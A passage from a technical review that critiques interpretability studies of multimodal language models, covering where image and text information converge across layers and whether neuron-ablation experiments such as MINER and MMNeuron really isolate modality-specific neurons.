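*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) seems to put the change later. It divides the information about the prediction into parts that come only from vision, only from language, or from a combination of the two. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision-only part declines with depth, while the language-only part rises sharply in the late layers and dominates at the end. The paper attributes this to visual information moving into the question's tokens, where it counts as language, rather than being lost. The information may stay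 there for many layers before it affects the prediction. The paper also describes an experiment that blocks image-to-question attention in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B at once, which can test whether this route matters but not at which layers.

Shanbhag and colleagues argue that the models process the text first and retrieve visual information only near the end. Their main model is PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Its attention from the last position to the image peaked in layer 16, at an average of 0.0013 per image token, compared with 0.0047 to 0.0061 per text token.

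These per-token averages may understate the image's importance, because there are 1,024 image tokens. An average of 0.0005 per token would add up to about half of all the attention. The reported peak would add up to 1.33, but attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so it is unclear what the figures measure.

Their other main evidence comes from patching, which means replacing vectors in one layer with vectors from another. When they replaced the image tokens' vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4, the output hardly changed. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical, was 0.20. Doing the same with the text tokens gave a divergence of 34.23. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figures were 0.01 for image tokens and 11.36 for text tokens. They conclude that image vectors stay usable almost unchanged until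 the model retrieves them.

Another explanation fits the blocking experiments better. If the question's tokens already contain the relevant image information by layer 15, later layers rarely use the image positions, so changing what those positions contain makes little difference. The text patch also overwrites the last position, from which the model produces its answer, so a collapse is unsurprising. Patching early image vectors into the middle layers changed PaliGemma's output more than patching them into the last ones did (0.89 compared with 0.20), which also suggests that the model uses the image positions most before the final layers. Patching in the vectors of a different picture would be a better test. If the answer stayed the same, the model couldn't be retrieving much from those positions in the late layers.

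Shanbhag and colleagues also switched off the attention heads that paid most attention to the image and had another model judge PaliGemma's output:

| Heads removed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

With only 100 to 200 pictures, the small changes could easily be chance. The drop in captions to 66% is harder to dismiss as chance, but there was no comparison with removing 20 random heads. Question answering was no worse with 20 heads removed than with none. The paper's description of the method lists 5, 20 and 50 heads, which doesn't match the numbers in the results. The experiment also can't show when the modalities combine, because it ranked heads by their attention to the image and did not compare early heads with late ones.

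Huang and colleagues' own test of how information moves doesn't identify a layer either. On 100 COCO samples, they added up the attention between each modality's tokens and the last token, and found that masking a modality's neurons lowered its total. They infer that these neurons direct how key information reaches the last token. However, the last token's attention always adds up to the same amount, so less attention to the image means more to something else. Masking random neurons would show whether the shift is specific to the selected ones.

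The importance of this direct route depends on the task. It hardly mattered for most of LLaVA's short answers, but Kaduri and colleagues found that blocking it substantially damaged longer image descriptions.

### Where the answer becomes readable

The usual tool for finding the read-out layer is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream after layer $l$, leaves out everything that later layers would add, and applies the model's output step immediately:

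$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. If the lens gives "red" a probability of 60% at the last position in layer 20, the answer can be read from the vector at that position and layer.

Failing to find the answer is less informative, because a layer can hold information in a form that $W_U$ doesn't decode. Wu and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-3 processing Chinese text. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation was more readable than chance. From about layer 17 until near the end, the English translation was more readable than the Chinese token.

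In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the answer becomes readable around the middle of the network. According to *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the probability of the lower-case answer rises there from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the kind of question. After about layer 20, this probability falls and the capitalised form replaces it. The model seems to determine the content before the capitalisation. Searching only for "Red" would therefore place the read-out several layers later than searching for "red".

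Huo and colleagues used the lens to support their three-stage account. They calculated the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. The entropy stayed high in the first layers, fell sharply in the middle and rose slightly at the end. It was generally higher for image tokens than for text tokens.

This is consistent with the three stages but doesn't test the claim that the first stage aligns images with words, because two equally concentrated predictions can be about different things. Huo and colleagues note that text-only models show a similar pattern when they process languages other than English, so the shape of the curve may have little to do with images.

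The lens's output is harder to interpret at image positions, where there is usually no correct next word. Huo and colleagues gave InstructBLIP an aerial picture of New York and applied the lens to its second image token. The top prediction was an end-of-text marker, with a probability below 40% even in the output layer, but "Baltimore" was among the leading candidates in earlier layers. They suggest that an image token holds a mixture of concepts instead of a single word.

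Wu and colleagues tried an easier case, using plain red, green, blue or black images. In LLaVA's best intermediate layers, the closest word was the right colour at slightly more than 20% of image positions. That is impressive for a choice from the whole vocabulary, but most positions were still closest to another word.

### How much depends on the model

| Study | Model (layers in the language model) | Measure | Layers found |
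|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL (28), Qwen2-Audio (32) | Location of high-scoring neurons | Mostly shallow, a few in the last layers |
| Huo and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP (32 each) | Number of domain-specific neurons, entropy under the logit lens | Changes in the middle and near the output |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B, Chameleon-7B, SALMONN | Similarity of matching and mismatched pairs | Intermediate |
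| Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B, Gemma-3-12B | Similarity of image vectors to text counterparts | Later layers |
| *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | Blocked attention from question to image | 0 to 4, and around 10 |
| The same | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | Answer readable at the last position | Around the middle |
| *How Vision Becomes Language* | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Information only from vision or only from language | Late rise in the language-only part |
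| Shanbhag and colleagues | PaliGemma-3B (18) | Attention from the last position to the image | Peak in layer 16 |

The widest gap in this table, between shallow neurons and late similarity, comes from the measures used. Architecture can't explain it, because Huang and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues both studied Qwen2-VL. Nikankin and colleagues compared three models with different training histories. Gemma-3's language model was trained on images from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model. Yet in all three models, the circuits for pictures and text had almost nothing in common at the positions of the picture or list.

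Some of the other differences depend on the model. The simplest is depth, since layer 10 is a quarter of the way through LLaVA-1.5-13B but more than halfway through PaliGemma-3B.

The connector also affects where the modalities converge. LLaVA passes the image features through a small network that doesn't receive the instruction. InstructBLIP's connector, called a Q-Former, uses the instruction to select which image features to extract. The image and the instruction therefore interact before the first layer of InstructBLIP's language model, so searching that model's layers can't reveal where they first interact.

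Models also differ in which tokens can attend to which. With one-way attention, tokens can't attend to later ones, so attention from an image to text that follows it is always zero, whatever the model has learned. Shanbhag and colleagues found some attention from image tokens to text tokens in both PaliGemma models, but exactly none in Qwen2-VL-2B. They interpret the zero as a sign of textual bias, but one-way attention would also produce it if the image came before the text.

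The route can also differ between models. Serra and colleagues identified the end-of-image marker as the main route in Chameleon. An experiment that blocked only the image tokens would leave that route open and could wrongly suggest that the model hardly uses the picture.

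## Switching the selected neurons off and measuring performance

Because a neuron's position doesn't show whether performance depends on it, Huang and colleagues switched the selected neurons off and reran the benchmarks. Scores fell sharply in both models. In Qwen2-Audio, however, the mask used for the main result comes from a text-only benchmark. It therefore contains no neurons selected for sound, yet applying it cuts speech transcription accuracy by nearly half.

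The size of any drop in performance depends on how many neurons are switched off and at which tokens, which modalities they are specific to, and what value replaces their activations.

### What to put in place of the activation

Switching a neuron off usually means setting its activation to zero, which is MINER's default. This removes the neuron's term $h_n v_n$ from the FFN's sum. Setting the activation to some other number $c$ makes the neuron add the same vector, $c\,v_n$, to the residual stream at every token.

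Huang and colleagues compared setting the selected neurons to zero, to −0.1, and to the lowest activation in the layer. They report that the choice of value had a large influence and that a slightly negative value lowered performance. Setting random neurons below zero had no effect, so they take the drop as indirect evidence that the selected neurons matter.

That evidence is weak, since a constant push can do harm even if the original activation was useless. A 2% mask of Qwen2-VL has about 379 neurons per layer. If their output vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, setting them all to −0.1 adds a vector of length 1.9 (0.1 × √379) to every token. The lowest activation in a layer could be a single extreme value such as −20, and giving that value to all 379 neurons would add a vector of length 390. (This assumes that the activation is the product of the gate and "up" values.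 The gate's output alone can't fall below about −0.28, so replacing that would be much milder.)

If a neuron's activation is usually 5, setting it to zero and setting it to −0.1 are almost the same intervention, because the first changes it by 5 and the second by 5.1. If setting such neurons to −0.1 does much more damage than setting them to zero, the extra damage is very unlikely to come from losing what they normally contribute.

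Setting a neuron's activation to zero may disrupt the model even if the neuron carries no information about the input. Suppose its activation is 5 on every token. Later layers have adjusted to that constant during training, so removing it may disrupt them. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average over many texts avoids this, because the average is also 5. A third option is to use the neuron's activation on a slightly different input that has a different correct answer, called a counterfactual value.

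Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared zero, mean and counterfactual values on Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model. They wanted to know whether language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on different neurons. They used pairs of problems such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", and scored each neuron by

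$$(h_n^{\text{original}} - h_n^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_n}$$

where $y$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. This is the gradient-times-activation score with the alternative activation as the reference point instead of zero. For each task they selected the top 0.1% of neurons (1,769 in this model), replaced their activations, and tested the model on other tasks. Each cell below gives the average loss of accuracy on other tasks from the same domain, then on tasks from different domains, in percentage points:

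| Domain of the selected neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the size of the effect depended on the method. Counterfactual values reduced accuracy by two to five times as much as zeros did. Han and colleagues expected this, because a counterfactual value pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer instead of just withholding information. Their selection score also estimates the effect of this same replacement, which gives the counterfactual method an advantage. MINER has a similar match between selection and test, since it selects neurons with high activations, and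 these change the most when set to zero.

Han and colleagues warn that setting neurons to zero can put a model in an unnatural state and so lower performance for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. Their results are somewhat reassuring, because zeroing neurons did hardly more damage outside the domain they were selected for than setting them to their mean activation. But they changed only 0.1% of the neurons, while MINER usually changes 2%, so the result may not hold for MINER.

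Counterfactual values would be easy to try on images. Two photographs of the same size produce the same number of tokens, so one could insert the activations for a blue car while the model processes a red one. That would find neurons involved in recognising colour. It would miss a neuron whose activation is 6 on every photograph and 0 on text, because swapping one photograph for another would not change its activation. Zero, or an average over image and text tokens, would be a better replacement value for studying the modality rather than the content of a picture.

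The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the replacement value. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* reports that setting language neurons to zero in text models clearly raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) without a matching drop in task scores. Replacing the activations with much lower values, such as each neuron's 10th percentile, did lower task scores. According to the paper, zero isn't necessarily a true "off" value, which is plausible for neurons whose resting activation is slightly negative.

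### How many neurons, and at which tokens

MINER usually switches off 2% of neurons, a compromise between 1%, which had little effect, and 5%, which nearly destroyed performance. In Qwen2-VL, 1% is about 5,300 neurons, 2% is about 10,600 and 5% is about 26,500, without accounting for overlap between modalities.

If performance stays flat as the first neurons are switched off and then drops steeply, the neurons may back each other up. If two neurons both supply the fact that the car is red, removing either one changes little, but removing both loses the fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports something like this in a 7B text model, for neurons tied to one kind of fact, such as where companies have their headquarters. Accuracy on most kinds of fact fell substantially once 3,000 or 10,000 of their neurons were off. For most kinds, the damage from switching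 off 3,000 came from losing the whole group together.

A steep drop could also mean that the mask is large enough to include neurons that all tasks depend on. In the same study, switching off one relation's neurons had little effect on other relations until the group became large. When 50,000 neurons for the company headquarters relation were switched off, accuracy on every relation approached zero, possibly because some of those neurons support text generation generally.

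Han and colleagues measured how selectivity changes with size in Qwen2.5-32B, using counterfactual values:

| Share of neurons replaced | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Increasing the share of neurons switched off from 0.05% to 5% nearly tripled the performance drop within the domain but multiplied the drop outside it by 14. Choosing a mask size because it produces a large drop, as MINER does, therefore tends to favour less specific masks.

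The share of neurons switched off doesn't explain a collapse by itself, though. Han and colleagues also set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero and asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model answered in grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. When they switched off the top 5% of language neurons instead, it got the physics right but used bad grammar. This is only one example, and it comes from a larger model than MINER's, but it suggests that the near-collapse at 5% in MINER depends a lot on which neurons its scores select.

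MINER's default mask includes the neurons for all modalities, so its main results never test image neurons or audio neurons alone. The mask also has one entry for each neuron in each layer and none for individual tokens, so it switches a selected neuron off at every token. A neuron selected because it is active on the photograph of the car is also off while the model processes the question and writes "red". If accuracy falls, the missing activation could have been at any of those positions. An intervention can be limited to some tokens, as Lin and colleagues did with the positions of a recording.

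### Qwen2-VL, task by task

The mask that lowers Qwen2-VL's average to 0.24 comes from MMLU, which has only text, and MSVD-QA, which has questions about videos. These are the scores behind that average:

| Task and measure | No mask | Mask from MMLU and MSVD-QA | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, accuracy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 56% |
| COCO captions, BLEU | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| COCO captions, S-BERT | 0.79 | 0.15 | 81% |
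| COCO captions, CIDEr | 0.36 | 0.17 | 53% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.69 | 0.41 | 41% |
| MSVD-QA, accuracy | 0.51 | 0.31 | 39% |

BLEU counts the word sequences that a caption shares with captions written by people. CIDEr does the same but gives more weight to distinctive phrases. S-BERT uses a separate model to compare the meanings of whole sentences.

Captioning makes up half of the headline average. If each of the four tasks is counted once, the average falls from about 0.63 to 0.31. The absolute drop is still 0.32, but the relative drop is 51% instead of 57%. Neither average has a clear meaning, because CIDEr isn't a percentage and can exceed 1, and a BLEU score of 0.10 before masking can't fall by much in absolute terms.

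MMLU and MSVD-QA, which supplied the data for the mask, lost smaller shares of their accuracy than the two tasks with photographs, which supplied none. Part of this difference is due to guessing. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing alone should give an accuracy of about 0.25. MMLU's margin above that level fell from 0.44 to 0.16, a loss of 64%. Even so, the mask severely damages tasks that depend on photographs, although none of its neurons were selected on photographs.

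Neurons selected on video may also process photographs, or the mask may contain neurons the model needs to read a question and write any answer. The caption results fit the second explanation a little better, because a damaged model has more chances to go wrong in a sentence than in a one-word answer. But captions may also need more information from the picture than one-word answers do.

The three caption measures indicate different amounts of damage. An S-BERT score of 0.15 suggests that the captions were almost unrelated to the reference captions, but CIDEr kept nearly half its value. Huang and colleagues publish only the scores, without examples of the masked model's captions that would show what happened.

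### Qwen2-Audio and a mask made without sound

For Qwen2-Audio, a mask built on MMLU alone lowers the average the most, from 0.69 to 0.31. MMLU contains no audio, so Huang and colleagues must have selected these neurons using only text and special tokens. LibriSpeech accuracy here is the word recognition rate, roughly the share of words the model transcribes correctly.

| Data used for the mask | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound | Average |
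|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The mask made from text alone (MMLU) harmed transcription far more than the mask made from transcription itself (LibriSpeech). The model got 53% of the words right under the MMLU mask, compared with 85% under the LibriSpeech mask. Transcription therefore depends heavily on neurons that score high on text, so it is hard to attribute the headline result to removing audio-specific neurons.

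The MMLU mask may have hurt transcription because a transcript is text. The neurons are off while the model writes each word, and it may need them for writing rather than for processing the recording. If writing were the whole problem, one would expect accuracy to fall less on VocalSound, where the answers are single labels such as "cough". Instead, the mask removed 58% of the model's VocalSound accuracy above chance (about 0.17, since there are six possible answers), compared with 44% for transcription. However, VocalSound's prompt also requires more reading, because it lists the six categories. The model may have processed the sound well but failed to connect it with the list.

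On MMLU, all seven masks, including those that combined two datasets, reduced accuracy from 0.40 to 0.01 or less. A model that had forgotten every fact in the benchmark but still answered with a letter would score about 0.25, even if it always answered "A", provided the correct answers are spread evenly. To score 0.01, a model has to either choose a wrong answer almost every time or give replies that the scoring program can't read.

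The second possibility seems much more likely, although this is an inference from the scores. The MMLU prompt shows worked examples and ends with "Answer:", so the model has to continue with a letter. A masked model that replied with an empty line, a repeated phrase or a comment on the question would get no credit, even if it still had the knowledge. The masked models can't have lost the ability to write altogether, since two of the single-dataset masks left transcription at or above 0.85, but they may no longer be able to follow this format. Huang and colleagues could check by comparing the probabilities the masked model gives to the four letters, which would work whatever the model went on to write.

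MMLU's fall of 0.40 also accounts for 0.13 of the 0.38 drop in the three-task mean. On the two audio tasks alone, the MMLU mask still lowers the average from 0.84 to 0.47, a large effect that doesn't depend on how one interprets the zeros.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) has a similar problem. The study identified neurons that a vision-language model shares with a related text-only model, for example Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and switched them off. Accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures, fell to 0.0 in three models, while switching off random neurons reduced it notably less. The paper concludes that the shared neurons are indispensable for multimodal inference. But many MathVista questions are multiple choice, so a model that could no longer reason but still answered in the right format should get some right by chance.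 A score of zero is at least as consistent with a failure to produce any usable answer as with a loss of reasoning.

The MMLU mask had a much milder effect on Qwen2-VL, where TextVQA stayed at 0.87 and MSVD-QA at 0.50. The audio results therefore don't show that every multimodal model depends this heavily on the neurons selected with MMLU, especially as Qwen2-Audio was already much weaker on MMLU before any masking.

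### Text, special and image neurons in turn

Huang and colleagues ran one test that separates the modalities. They selected neurons on COCO and switched off the text, special and image groups, alone and in combination, while Qwen2-VL wrote captions. They report that the captions became significantly worse as they switched off more groups.

The number of neurons switched off probably rose with the number of modalities. If each of the three groups has an equal share of a 2% mask, one group contains about 0.67% of the model's neurons, two contain 1.33% and all three contain 2%, less any overlap. Since a 1% mask had minimal impact in the test of mask size, switching off one group should have little effect and switching off all three should have a large one, even if every neuron in the mask did the same job. Comparing equal numbers of neurons, for example 3,500 image neurons with 3,500 drawn from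 all three groups, would separate the effect of the number of neurons from the effect of the number of modalities.

Huang and colleagues rescale each caption measure to run from 0 to 1, which makes it harder to see how much each group of neurons matters. If the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a fall in BLEU from 0.10 to 0.09 looks the same as a fall from 0.10 to 0.01. The main results show that the full COCO mask had a large effect, with S-BERT falling from 0.79 to 0.14 and CIDEr from 0.36 to 0.18, but not how much of that effect came from the image neurons.

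The text neurons in this test are also unusual because Huang and colleagues selected them using COCO's single fixed prompt, which includes sample captions about motorcycles. Even a large effect from masking these neurons would be hard to interpret as evidence about text in general.

### Why MMNeuron found much smaller effects

When Huo and colleagues switched off neurons specific to visual domains, the models barely got worse. This table shows their results for LLaVA-NeXT. The scores are for the model with domain neurons off in the vision encoder, the projector and the language model together, and the shifts show how far this moved the vectors in the last layer:

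| Domain | Neurons off in the language model | Score before and after | Shift, all modules | Shift, language model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 683 | 74.9 → 73.5 | 17.19% | 0.01% |
| Medicine | 915 | 34.4 → 34.5 | 30.98% | 0.01% |
| Driving | 1,536 | 20.6 → 24.2 | 35.74% | 0.02% |
| Documents | 423 | 59.2 → 57.0 | 46.75% | 0.10% |
| Remote sensing | 2,120 | 42.5 → 38.5 | 49.90% | 0.02% |

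The shift is the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector:

$$d = \frac{\lVert H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert H_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

For remote sensing, the vectors moved by half their own length, but accuracy fell by only 4.0 points, the largest fall in the study. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully use domain-specific information. They think the information is present in the last layer but hardly affects the answer.

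Another explanation is that $d$ measures distance but not direction. The model chooses between "yes" and "no" according to which of two fixed vectors has the larger product with the final vector (apart from a normalisation step). A change at right angles to the difference between those two vectors doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. Much of the shift also isn't specific to the selected neurons, because switching off random neurons moved the vectors too, by 8% to 33% on average in LLaVA-NeXT.

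Nearly all of the shift in LLaVA-NeXT's last layer comes from switching off neurons in the vision encoder. Switching off the language-model neurons alone shifted that layer by at most 0.10%, so their small effect on performance is unsurprising. Only these neurons are comparable to MINER's. In InstructBLIP, switching off the language-model neurons shifted the last layer by 7% to 12% and slightly raised the scores in all five domains. The biggest rise, from 28.1 to 32.6 in medicine, was larger than any fall in either model.

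The rise in LLaVA-NeXT's driving score looks like an error. Switching off the neurons in the projector changed the last layer's vectors by 0.0% and left the scores in the other four domains unchanged. Yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2, which shouldn't happen if the vectors didn't change. InstructBLIP's unmasked driving score is also 20.6, so someone may have copied this number into the wrong row, and LLaVA-NeXT's real starting score may have been about 24. In that case, switching off the neurons had no effect on driving.

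Switching off the neurons selected in MINER affects performance much more than switching off those selected in MMNeuron. One possible reason is that the masks differ in size. In MMNeuron, Huo and colleagues switched off between 410 and 2,120 of the roughly 352,000 neurons in each language model, or 0.1% to 0.6%, which is below the 1% that did little damage in MINER.

MMNeuron and MINER also selected different kinds of neuron. MMNeuron's entropy score favours specialised neurons, while MINER can also select neurons that are equally active for every modality. A model can probably work without a few neurons specialised for aerial photographs, since it can still use whatever it uses for pictures in general. Neurons used for every modality are much harder to replace. In Zhao and colleagues' emotion experiments, switching off entropy-selected neurons also did little damage in two of three audio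 models.

*CRANE* (2026) tests the effect of selection more directly, again using languages. It masks equal numbers of neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, selected either by how often they are active, using measures such as LAPE, or by their relevance to the model's output. Masking the LAPE neurons produced small changes of similar size in every language. Masking the relevance-selected neurons reduced performance in the target language much more. For Vietnamese, accuracy on a reading test fell from 0.37 to 0.22. Each question has four options, so the model started not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing and ended slightly below it.

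If the same holds for pictures, the small effects Huo and colleagues found may be due more to the entropy score than to how models use domain knowledge. Masking remote-sensing neurons selected by relevance would be a fairer test of their conclusion.

### Tests on newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have directly repeated MINER's experiment on newer models. The closest work is by Lin and colleagues, who studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The neurons they selected are active for the same concept in sound and in text, so they aren't modality-specific in MINER's sense. But the intervention is the same as MINER's: they set FFN activations to zero and measure the effect on performance.

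One study used four tasks: recognising animal sounds, emotions, a speaker's gender and the language of a recording. The researchers switched off more and more of the neurons selected for one task and checked whether performance on that task dropped before performance on the other three. Performance on the target task dropped first in all four cases in both Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this required switching off between 0.2% and 0.7% of the FFN neurons, or roughly 1,100 to 3,700. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, the target task was affected first in only two of the four cases.

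A mask at most a third the size of MINER's can cause targeted damage in a newer model. This supports the general idea that small groups of neurons can matter to particular abilities. It doesn't confirm MINER's own result, because Lin and colleagues' distinctiveness score leaves out neurons that are highly active on everything. MINER's selection includes those neurons, and they may account for much of the damage reported for MINER.

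## Ruling out general damage to the language model

A large drop in scores after ablation shows that a model depends on the selected neurons, but not what it uses them for. If they support something every task relies on, such as writing well-formed text, switching them off will lower scores on pictures, recordings and plain text alike. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that switching off just five of LLaVA-1.5-7B's roughly 352,000 FFN neurons left it unable to write anything meaningful.

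### Five neurons that disable a whole model

To find these neurons, the researchers scored each one by

$$I_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial a_{n,i}}\right|^{\alpha}|a_{n,i}|$$

where $a_{n,i}$ is the neuron's value on sample $i$, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's loss and $M$ is the number of samples. For a second model, InstructBLIP, they set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives the absolute value of gradient times activation. For LLaVA they set it to 0, so the gradient drops out and only the size of the activation counts. The LLaVA ranking is therefore a close relative of MINER's Mean, except that it ignores the sign.

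They used 300 photographs of each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and sofas, with the prompt "Describe the object in this image". They then switched off neurons from the top of the ranking downwards and tested the model on another 100 photographs of each kind, using two measures:

- **Perplexity** shows how badly the masked model predicts the description that the intact model wrote.
- **The CLIP score** is a separate model's estimate of how well a text matches a picture. It was about 30 for the intact models, and the researchers treat 22 or less as no better than a random pairing.

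They call it a complete collapse when perplexity rises at least tenfold in one step and the CLIP score is 22 or lower.

In LLaVA, switching off the same five neurons caused a collapse for all ten kinds of object. For cars, perplexity rose from 2.26 to about 8,560. Three of the neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, with layers numbered from 0 to 31. The collapse also occurred with text-only input, so these neurons can't be specific to images, although the researchers found them using only descriptions of photographs.

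The damage began before the collapse, when four neurons were off and perplexity was still stable. The CLIP score for cars had already fallen from 31 to 21, and outputs contained nonsense such as "archivi". The search adds neurons in a fixed order and doesn't test them one by one, so the fifth neuron might cause most of the damage by itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller set might be enough.

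They also report that four "neurons" are enough at down_proj, the last matrix of the FFN. These are output dimensions, not hidden units. With $v_{n,j}$ for entry $j$ of neuron $n$'s output vector, the unit they set to zero is

$$o_j = \sum_{n=1}^{11{,}008} h_n v_{n,j}$$

Zeroing one output unit removes what all 11,008 neurons in the layer add to one entry of the residual stream. Zeroing four output units is therefore not comparable to zeroing five hidden neurons, and we can't conclude from the smaller number that the output is more fragile.

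InstructBLIP was much harder to disable. It took switching off between 1,200 and 10,600 hidden neurons, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues describe 1,200 as less than a millionth of the model's parameters, but that divides a count of neurons by a count of weights. In fact, 1,200 neurons are 0.34% of the language model's neurons, and 10,600 are 3%, which is more than MINER switches off. The difference between the two models may also be smaller than it appears, because the researchers ranked the neurons with a different formula in each.

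The damage looked different when Lu and colleagues switched off units on the vision side. In LLaVA, the CLIP score fell to 22 or below only after they switched off at least 17% of the units in the vision encoder, or at least 61% of those in the projector. Perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. Some rise is inevitable even if the model still writes perfectly, because a model that can't see the dog in an image will give the word "dog" a lower probability. They interpret the result as a loss of sight with language intact. If a set of neurons inside the language model served only images, switching it off should have a similar effect, and the model should still write good sentences but describe the image wrongly.

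### Why a few huge activations can matter so much

Massive activations are entries in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and hardly change with the input. They often occur at the first token. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention whatever it contains. The first token is often a sink because an attention head's weights have to add up to 1 even when the head has no useful information to move, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

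One plausible link between the two is the rescaling step before each attention and FFN block, which brings every vector to a standard length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of about 1, so its length is about 64. If one entry becomes 1,000, the length rises to about 1,002, and rescaling leaves the other entries about 16 times smaller than they would otherwise be. The rescaled vector is then nearly the same for any token, which makes it a stable place for unused attention. Without the huge entry, that attention could shift to ordinary tokens and mix their contents into every later vector.

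A neuron can create such an entry if it has a very high activation and one large number in its output vector. That number may be what Yu and colleagues (2025), cited by Lu and colleagues, call a super weight, a single weight that the model can't function without. Removing the neuron, the weight or the output dimension would then break the same mechanism.

This could have happened in LLaVA. Neurons in layer 1 might write a huge value into the residual stream, and neurons in layer 30 might cancel it before the model produces its answer. Lu and colleagues don't test this, and they mention super weights only in passing. One check would be whether the two critical output dimensions in layer 1 are the same as the two in layer 30.

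Scores based on the mean or maximum would tend to select such neurons. Imagine a prompt with ten special tokens, the first of which opens the conversation, and compare two invented neurons:

| Activations on the ten special tokens | Prob | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on the first, 0 on the others | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 on every token | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Mean and Max rank the first neuron far higher, and MINER would label it a special-token neuron. Summing scores over thousands of samples wouldn't dilute the effect, because every prompt has a first token. Prob would rank the neuron low. Mean and Max could also miss a critical neuron if its huge activation were negative.

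### Could outliers explain MINER's results?

Nobody has shown that the selected neurons include any with extreme activations. Huang and colleagues report no check for such neurons, and they switch the selected neurons off at every token, including the first. Their text-only mask damaged speech transcription, as one would expect if some of the neurons served every task.

However, their results don't look like LLaVA's collapse. A model that produces only empty or repetitive output would score about zero on everything, but the masked Qwen2-VL still answered about 40% of TextVQA questions correctly under the most damaging mask. The grid of scores and rules is also evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Max would select a neuron with the highest activations in the model under any of the four rules, yet the Max masks left performance between 0.66 and 0.85.

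So either Qwen2-VL doesn't depend on a handful of such neurons, or Max misses them. That could happen if their large activations are negative, or if the scores use the gate's output and the extreme values come from the "up" side. The most extreme neuron also can't fully explain why one mask left only 0.17, because Max alone would have selected that neuron too, and the Max-only mask left 0.85 under the same rule.

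Milder general damage is harder to rule out. LLaVA's descriptions became partly unintelligible before its perplexity jumped, and MINER's very poor captions could have a similar cause. The controls below would help distinguish general damage from damage to one modality.

### Random masks and matched masks

The usual first control is to switch off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. In MINER, this changed almost nothing, so the drop in performance doesn't come from losing just any 2% of neurons.

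Comparing against a random mask doesn't rule out the possibility that the damage comes from a few vital neurons, because a random mask will usually miss them. Each neuron has a 2% chance of being in the mask, so if a model had five vital neurons, a random mask would contain at least one of them about 10% of the time, and all five about three times in a billion. Lu and colleagues drew their random masks only from neurons they had not identified as critical, so those masks couldn't contain any of the critical ones. Such a control confirms that the selected neurons are unusual but doesn't test whether they are specific to a modality.

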